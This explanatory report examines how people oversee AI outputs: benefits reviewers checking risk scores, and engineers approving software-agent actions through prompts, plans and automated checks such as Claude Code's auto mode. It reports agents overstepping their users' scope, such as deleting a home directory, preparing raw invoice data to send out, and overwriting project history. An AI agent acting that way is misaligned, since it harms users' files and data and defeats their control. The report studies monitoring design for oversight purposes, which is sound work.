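Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer, and are likely to accept it if checking is nearly as much work as doing the task. According to *AI Watchdog*, their five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking was easier than solving the problem independently.

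Most explanations of risk scores fail this test. A bar chart could show the benefits reviewer that "recorded wages" added most to the claimant's score, but it wouldn't help him check whether the wages were hers. A link to the tax record is better, but he could still click it, see £2,900 from Kestrel Freight and conclude that the system was right, even though the record belonged to someone else. The screen should therefore show the name, date of birth and National Insurance number on the tax record next to the claimant's own. Comparing them takes a few seconds, and a mismatch would reveal the error.

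People use evidence if it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdict about a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen, and they called the documents the most useful source of information whether or not the AI was right. But they used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed weak.

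*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that about two thirds of participants opened every document. In an earlier study that provided links to outside pages, people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. An agency can cheaply make a payslip easier to check by putting it on the reviewer's screen instead of in another system.

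A fluent written argument can mislead a reviewer when it is easier to agree with than to check. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that adding the AI's written reasoning made participants more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages did not.

Results from radiology seem at first to contradict this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

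| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with reasoning as when it came alone. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% if it didn't, so they can't have been checking the reasoning very closely.

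GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this greater accuracy, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. There is stronger reason for caution about the ranked list, which may have made radiologists feel that the right answer had to be one of the five. A benefits agency that wants to show alternatives should therefore give the evidence for each one and include "none of these" as an option.

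Changing the format may also affect only how often people agree with the system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often participants agreed with the advice, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which left them less accurate than the AI alone.

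### Three months of oversight work

Nearly all these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they can't show what happens when checking AI becomes part of someone's job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each week the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. They reviewed this sample after the conversations had taken place, rather than approving proposals in advance.

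This was *action research*, in which researchers study a working group, change something in response to its problems and see what happens. After six weeks, most of the tutors described the work as repetitive, and individual tutors called it "tiring", "boring" or "tedious". One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because it didn't feel like a tutor's job, though the number of hours wasn't the tutors' main complaint. Most also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

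In week nine the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to read;
- a way to save a conversation for later;
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments;
- a page for discussing conversations with other tutors;
- a way to message the student; and
- one revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' comments so far.

Tutors liked the filter and the discussion page most. The filter let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and the page gave them what one called "a sense of community". All but one felt more competent afterwards. But many still couldn't tell whether their comments mattered, because the assistant's instructions had changed only once.

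The tutors also didn't know what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that he had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and taken the opposite view of it in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error. The benefits agency would have the same problem if half its reviewers treated an unanswered message as grounds for suspension and half didn't.

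The study provides stronger evidence about the complaints than about whether the changes fixed them. It had eight participants and no comparison group, the changes were introduced together, and the tutors used them for only about three weeks. Nobody measured whether the tutors caught more mistakes. A filter that makes the work more interesting could even make the checking worse if reviewers use it to skip dull conversations that contain serious errors.

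### What a screen can't provide

A reviewer with 12 seconds per file can't form a provisional judgement, however well the agency designs the screen. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) cite research showing that people intervene less well when their workload is high. They propose sending only risky outputs to a person, but they have not tested their design with users. The agency should measure how long a careful check takes and use that to decide how many files its reviewers can handle.

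Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. If the agency audits only overrides, asking for a provisional decision could backfire, because a nervous reviewer will guess what the system proposed and write that down. A reasonable override that turns out to be wrong shouldn't count against the reviewer.

Consulting a colleague helps reviewers with cases that no rule covers. Before Faas and colleagues added the discussion page, tutors were already sharing anonymised conversations with each other through private channels. Benefits staff who shared real files this way could breach claimants' privacy, so the agency should give them a proper place to ask.

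Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events suggests that reviewers should alternate between checking proposals and other work to limit fatigue. Under EU aviation security rules, airport staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally spend no more than 20 minutes at a time on the images. Reading a benefits file is more active than watching X-ray images, so 20 minutes may be too short for reviewers, but a full day of approvals is probably too long.

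Reviewers also need regular practice judging files without AI to keep that skill, because showing them the evidence before the AI's proposal may not be enough. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 US adults judged health claims with an AI system that showed either its answer or the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and if anything slightly worse. The benefits agency could give each reviewer ten ordinary files a week with no proposal at any stage. Ten is a guess, and the agency should raise it if unaided decisions get worse.

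### Does a second reviewer help?

As with face matches, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors catch 84% together if their mistakes are unrelated. But each may take less care because the other is there. If both drop to 40%, they catch 64% together, barely more than one careful reviewer. If both drop to 35%, they catch 58%, so the agency pays two reviewers to catch fewer errors than one careful reviewer would.

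Hospitals have struggled to keep such checks independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital. When the rules required a second nurse to check, the first nearly always shared information that could influence the check, such as the dose she had calculated. The researchers found no clear link between required double checks and fewer errors.

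Seeing the same proposal can draw two reviewers toward the same answer even if they never speak. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with each other somewhat more than those who made a decision before seeing them. An agency might take such agreement as two independent confirmations of a suspension when both reviewers were partly repeating the system's proposal.

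The second reviewer should therefore see neither the proposal nor the first reviewer's decision. It helps even more if the two reviewers have different information, since two people who read the same false tax record will probably both believe it. For example, one could read the file while the other phones the employer.

Joint responsibility can also leave nobody feeling responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a formal analysis, treats as generally undesirable any arrangement that can make two people responsible at once. The agency can reduce this risk by naming one reviewer to make and answer for the final decision, and asking the other for a separate opinion.

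### One benefits case, step by step

The claimant reported £640 from Hill Street Nursery, but the tax office's records also show £2,900 from Kestrel Freight. The system estimates a 99% probability that she is ineligible. Her file goes to a reviewer because the two sources conflict, and her payments continue until someone decides. If a careful review takes 25 minutes on average, the agency's five reviewers can do about 420 a week, so they can't review all 1,000 proposals this way unless the agency hires more people.

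1. **The agency stores the proposal before the reviewer starts.** The system never receives the reviewer's notes, so it can't repeat his view back to him. *Experimental support: limited, from the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues compared.*

2. **The reviewer reads the evidence without the score or the proposal.** The payslip and the tax record appear side by side, with the identity details on each. The agency mixes ordinary claims into the queue, because otherwise the reviewer would know that every file came with a proposal to suspend. *Experimental support: good for showing advice later. In *First Impressions* (2026), for example, AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers more when they came before the reviews than after. The mixed queue rests on reasoning alone.*

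3. **He writes a provisional decision and the fact it depends on.** He types, "Keep paying unless the Kestrel Freight job is hers." This gives him a view of his own to compare with the proposal. *Experimental support: good that it makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but weak that it improves accuracy overall.*

4. **The screen shows the proposal and where it differs from his decision.** It links to the tax record instead of offering a persuasive paragraph. He sees that the date of birth on the record is not the claimant's. *Experimental support: good for evidence that is easy to check. Doctors did well with a comparison of the two views, but nobody has separated its effect from the rest of that system.*

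5. **He looks for a fact from outside the file.** He phones the claimant, who says she has never worked for Kestrel Freight, and asks the company for the employee's National Insurance number. The file can't settle the question, because the system and the reviewer may both be relying on the same false record. *Experimental support: none directly, though child welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores when they had information of their own.*

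6. **A colleague gives a separate opinion if the reviewer and the system still disagree, or if a suspension could cost the claimant her home.** She sees the evidence and the notes of the phone calls, but not the proposal or his decision. The software sends her the file automatically, which spares him extra paperwork. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people who had decided first were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. *Experimental support: indirect.*

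7. **The first reviewer decides and records what would have changed his mind.** He writes, "I kept paying because the Kestrel Freight record belongs to someone else. I would have suspended if the National Insurance number had been hers." Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, recommends recording such a condition because another person can test it, whereas "evidence reviewed" could describe any decision. He would write the same two sentences if he accepted a proposal. *Experimental support: none. Lumbroso's argument is conceptual.*

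8. **The agency tells him how the case turned out.** Two weeks later the tax office confirms that it attached the wrong person's wages to her record, and the agency checks whether the same fault affected anyone else. The reviewer learns that his call was worth making. *Experimental support: none, although the tutors' main complaint was that they never found out whether their work had changed anything.*

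## How should people approve the actions of software agents?

The tax office attached a stranger's wages to one claimant's record, and the benefits agency wants to know whether the same fault affected anyone else. An engineer tells a *software agent*, an AI system that works through a task by itself using tools such as a command line, a database or email, "Find the records with the wrong wages and correct them." The agent splits the job into steps. Before many of them, it shows her an *approval prompt*, which asks for permission to take the step.

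A benefits reviewer decides one case at a time from a file that holds most of what the decision depends on, while the engineer gets a long series of small requests about a single job, each showing very little of that job.

### Many small steps

Wang, Li and Tian looked at 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 prompted users to approve actions during a task (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). An ordinary programming job, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can produce dozens of these prompts. If an engineer gets 60 and spends half a minute on each, she loses half an hour and interrupts her other work 60 times.

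Many people gradually stop paying attention to the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions, which is called *approval fatigue*. In a survey of 16 agent users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Clicking "Always Allow" also approves actions the user hasn't seen yet.

Reading an approval prompt may not help much, because it shows a command and the harm comes from the command's effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the computer treated the tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory and deleted that instead. Where a report showed whether the user could recover, 40%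 of the harm was permanent. People report disasters more often than near misses, so these figures don't show how common such accidents are.

Some harm comes only from a combination of steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only the summary totals from some invoices to an auditor. Early in the job, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

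### What happened in Claude Code

The largest body of data on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day will see about one dangerous command a week. A reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts. The approval rates for commands and plans also measure different things, since people often reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way.

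Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. The company also ran the same commands past *auto mode*, in which a separate AI model checks actions in place of the user. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two compared on each command:

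| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the automated check caught it 89% of the time. Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The automated check performed equally well regardless of session length.

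Adding the testers' review to the check would have helped very little. Together they stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers seem to have been weakest where the agent's user would have needed them most, since they refused only about 5% of the commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of theirs, and a developer with a live database open may read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The company doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Even so, these faults would have to be very large to account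 for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Data from real use suggest the same but are easier to dispute. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

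Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and in October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off, so for those users auto mode added a check.

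Some decisions still go to a person. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The check should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation, and a user who wants to take one must leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to *production* systems, the live ones that customers depend on, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions. The experiment casts some doubt on that advice, unless people read more carefully when they review less often.

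### Showing the consequence

Better prompts might rescue some of this. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each, for 960 decisions in total. Half the actions broke the instructions the user had given at the start. The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
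|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the summary that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The summary links to the two log entries that support this, but the reviewer still has to compare the attachment with the instruction to send totals only.

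Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising those facts into a summary lowered unsafe approvals further, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but this additional gain is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also refused more legitimate actions, so part of the benefit could come from a greater readiness to object. They probably also became better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, since d′, the measure of this skill in signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the ordinary prompt to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the summary.

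The summary didn't help in the most complex cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions with the log and the same number with the summary. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through three files.

Half the actions in this study were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary work. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers who performed as they did with the summary would stop about eight of the 10, but would also refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate actions. At 33 seconds each, 60 prompts would take the engineer about half an hour, which is all the time she was trying to save. A summary of consequences therefore suits a few important steps better than every step.

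Reviewers also depend on whatever produces the summary they read. Hossain and colleagues built software that records what the agent does and tracks which files came from which data. It detected 107 of 120 violations in their tests, and reviewers don't see the violations it misses. When the software blocked actions without human review, the number of runs in which one agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of legitimate jobs it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest letting software block the violations it can recognise and send a person the cases where its records are incomplete, pointing out what is missing.

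### Five places to put the person

| Design | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Every action, before it happens | Attention runs out, and single steps hide the whole |
| Approval of a plan | The approach, before work starts | The plan omits details that can do harm |
| Fixed rules, with a person for the remainder | Whatever the rules don't settle | People write rules that settle little |
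| Automated checks with escalation | What the check can't resolve | The check doesn't know what the user meant |
| Review of finished work | Whether to keep the result | Some actions can't be undone |

Step-by-step approval works tolerably well for short jobs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of these seven. That is far better than the testers' 13.6%, though the tasks differed greatly. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and seven of them deserved a refusal.

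People can approve an agent's plan before it starts work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code first sets out everything it intends to do and the user can edit the plan. In the engineer's case, the plan might be to list the mismatched records, check each against the tax office's data, correct the wages, and write to the claimants. She would probably notice the last step, since nobody had asked for letters.

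*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding in a few lines, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan has no way to catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, the plan "Correct the wages" looks the same whether the agent will work on a test copy or on the live database.

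Some of Yan's participants set fixed rules, which seem to let people decide once and stop being asked. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far, the worst result of the three groups.

The main problem was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Having written the rules may have made them feel protected, but the study can't establish that, because they saw prompts only where their own rules required them. Organisations may do better than individuals, because an administrator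 can write "never delete from the live database" once for everyone and doesn't have to decide again when tired or rushed.

In Yan's third group, an automated check passed routine actions and escalated the rest to people. It escalated all seven actions that went too far, but people then approved 46% of them. Escalation adds protection only if the reviewer treats an escalated case differently from an ordinary prompt.

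Claude Code checks actions in a similar order, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Fixed rules first allow actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can reverse later. A fast filter screens everything else and errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter blocked. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way to continue. In Anthropic's early tests, the whole process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

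In most of those misses, the check detected the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results on deliberately vague requests. The automated checks in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went outside the permitted scope. Claude Code's check did best, but it blocked only 11 of 24 such actions and also blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, while most of the actions here broke only an unstated limit. For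 example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without adding that it should leave other people's files alone.

Of the 143 actions that went out of scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Stronger models can't infer a rule that appears in neither place, and they didn't reliably help in the tests. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checks missed between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones. When they reran the full tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These limits were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key, but users' own instructions will have gaps. Still, writing "only my files, only in the test environment" takes ten seconds, and stating limits did more good in these tests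 than anyone has achieved by reading approval prompts.

Reviewing finished work lets a person see the whole result, but not everything the agent did along the way. For example, a command that deletes a backup leaves no trace in the code. Among the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, only slightly fewer than the 67% among other respondents. Careful review is also hard to sustain, since 69% of all respondents agreed that checking line by line can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may be more or less careful than other developers.

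Software can make this kind of review safer by holding back the agent's changes until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this and also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the file system succeeded as often as they did without it, and with fewer interruptions. The method can't take back a sent email or a leaked password.

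Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents on the company's models appear irreversible. At that rate, there would be about one irreversible action for every two 60-step jobs. However, the estimate relies on an AI model's reading of each action in isolation, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo many actions. An agent that handles payments or customers' letters would take irreversible actions much more often.

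*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvals on the assumption that each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next one. In those simulations, reducing the number of prompts helped only when the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

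The designs combine easily, and the engineer could use most of them on one job:

1. She states the limits: work on a copy of the data, touch only the wages field, and contact nobody.
2. She reads the plan and removes the letters to claimants.
3. The agent works on the copy without interrupting her, while an automated check blocks anything outside the limits.
4. She gets a list of 340 proposed corrections, with the old value, the new value and the tax record for each. She sees that 12 of them would reduce a claimant's recorded wages to zero, and opens those files.
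5. She approves the change to the live database herself, after making sure that the agency can reverse it.

The reviewer makes three decisions instead of 60. Each takes longer than a click, and she can see what she is deciding. No experiment has tested this whole arrangement. The list is probably the weakest part, because scrolling through 340 rows will tire a person much as 340 prompts would have.

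### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues first describe the limits of the user's attention. The user of an agent is trying to get a job done and is also supposed to judge its safety, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgement, and people struggle to switch to slow, careful judgement when an unusual request arrives. The paper also applies Bainbridge's warning about lost practice to agents. People who no longer do the work know less about what they are checking, so they rely on the agent's own account of it and learn still less.

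Software agents add a danger that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, that training could reward confident, easily skimmed explanations, which would make the next system harder to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, also warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or the pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat them as a sign of what the user wants.

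The evidence for these claims is uneven. The fall in the testers' catch rate fits the argument about attention, but it doesn't show that they lost skill, since a tired person can recover overnight. For the claim about lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early studies of people writing with AI. They don't report an experiment that follows people who supervise agents for months and then tests what they can still do. The training loop is a reasoned possibility, but nobody has measured it yet.

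Usage data can be read more hopefully. People new to Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. They may also just have been giving the agent harder jobs. An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether people intervened at the right moments.

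People may oversee agents badly because products ask them the wrong questions, hundreds of times a day, and they might do better with a few decisions that matter. Developers' habits lend this some support. They push back on plans, and when Wu and colleagues asked where an agent should stop and check in, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when the instructions were ambiguous. Developers who routinely inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were also less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, possibly because they had something concrete to look at.

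Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. Their own remedies include limits within which an agent can act freely, review of related actions as one batch, and a stop before consequential steps. But they don't think better-designed decisions are enough. Fewer prompts reduce fatigue, but someone who approves three plans a day still isn't writing the database queries, and in two years may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. They therefore also want employers to provide breaks and rotation, regular work without AI, and targets that don't reward quick approval.

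They answer the objection that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action. A harder objection is that preserving a person's skill at catching dangerous commands may be a waste of effort if an automated check catches 89% of them and a person 14%, as in the Claude Code results.

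That objection is strong for commands that are dangerous whoever runs them, but much weaker for limits the user hasn't stated. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can supply information the user never gave, and the 132 unstated rules support this. The engineer needs to know the wages database well enough to say what the agent may touch and to recognise that a claimant with two jobs should have two wage records, even if software can spot a destructive command faster than she can. She needs regular practice without AI to keep that knowledge, just as the benefits reviewers do.

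## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These answers are some evidence that people look at the outputs, but they don't show how many mistakes those people catch.

### Why the override rate misleads

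The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software already logs every override. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its system with a more accurate one, and its reviewers also get better at catching errors but refuse slightly more right proposals. For every 1,000 proposals:

| | Current system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 90% |
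| False override rate | 1% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 9 |
| Right proposals refused | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| All overrides | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| Mistakes without review | 50 | 10 |
| Mistakes after review | 39.5 | 20.8 |

Review removes a fifth of the mistakes in the first case and doubles them in the second. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, review still reduces the weighted harm in both, from 200 to 129.5 in the first and from 40 to 23.8 in the second. The override rate hardly changes between the two cases, so a manager who sees only that there were about 29 overrides can't tell how review affected either mistakes or harm.

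*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This comparison exposes a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes, but it would miss one who overrode 50 of the 1,000 proposals at random. That reviewer's override rate would match the current system's 5% error rate, but they would catch only two or three of the 50 wrong proposals and refuse 47 or 48 right ones.

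### Seeded cases

To measure the catch rate, an organisation needs some proposals it knows are wrong. Airports have long used a similar method called *threat image projection*, in which software adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspected threat, the software reveals whether it was fictional. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

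The benefits agency could run a similar test with *seeded cases*:

1. A team outside the review unit takes old suspensions that a tribunal overturned, and changes the names and dates.
2. It puts ten a week into the queue, each with an ordinary-looking score and proposal.
3. The software records the reviewer's decision and blocks any real payment change or letter.
4. The reviewer then learns that the case was a test and what was wrong with it.

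If reviewers catch 40 of the first 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 370 cases, or about 37 weeks at ten cases a week.

Seeding correct proposals to measure the false override rate is less practical. If reviewers refused 2 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. That range includes the break-even rate of about 2.1%, so the test couldn't show whether review reduces mistakes. There are only about 30 real overrides a week, so the agency could recheck them all and would learn more that way.

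*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats also tended to catch more of the real items. But screeners overall did better on the projected threats, so a seeded score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons. The agency's old tribunal cases have a similar bias, because they contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

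Seeded cases also have to look ordinary, because people may take more care with a case they know is a test. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason why announced tests can inflate accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, sends its own analysts mock cases with invented suspects and genuine police packaging. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts completed 901 of these between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as mock cases.

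Even a well-disguised test can change what it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment they added test screens, 80% of which contained one of the two letters. On the ordinary screens, students' catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second increase could be due to chance. A benefits agency whose test cases mostly contained wrong wages might therefore train its reviewers to look for wrong wages and overestimate how well they catch a mistaken address. It should vary the errors and add new kinds as it discovers them.

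### A second look without the first answer

Seeded cases can't reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. To find those, the agency can give a random sample of real files to a second reviewer who sees neither the proposal nor the first decision. Houston's firearms examiners use this method for some cases. In an ordinary check, the second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions, but in a *blind verification* the laboratory hides them, and a manager compares the two results afterwards.

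The sample needs to include accepted proposals, because they contain the missed errors. With the current system, reviewers accept about 970 proposals a week, of which 30 are wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain about three of the wrong ones. If the second reviewer catches 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the agency will estimate about 18 missed errors a week instead of 30. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be lower still. When the two disagree, someone has to find out who was right, ideally by getting new evidence from the employer or the tax office.

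A second review that isn't blind or independent can go badly wrong. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, a team of attorneys read a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. Because the selection was random, Daniel Ho and colleagues could compare checked and unchecked cases in their study of nearly 600,000 decisions, *Quality review of mass adjudication*.

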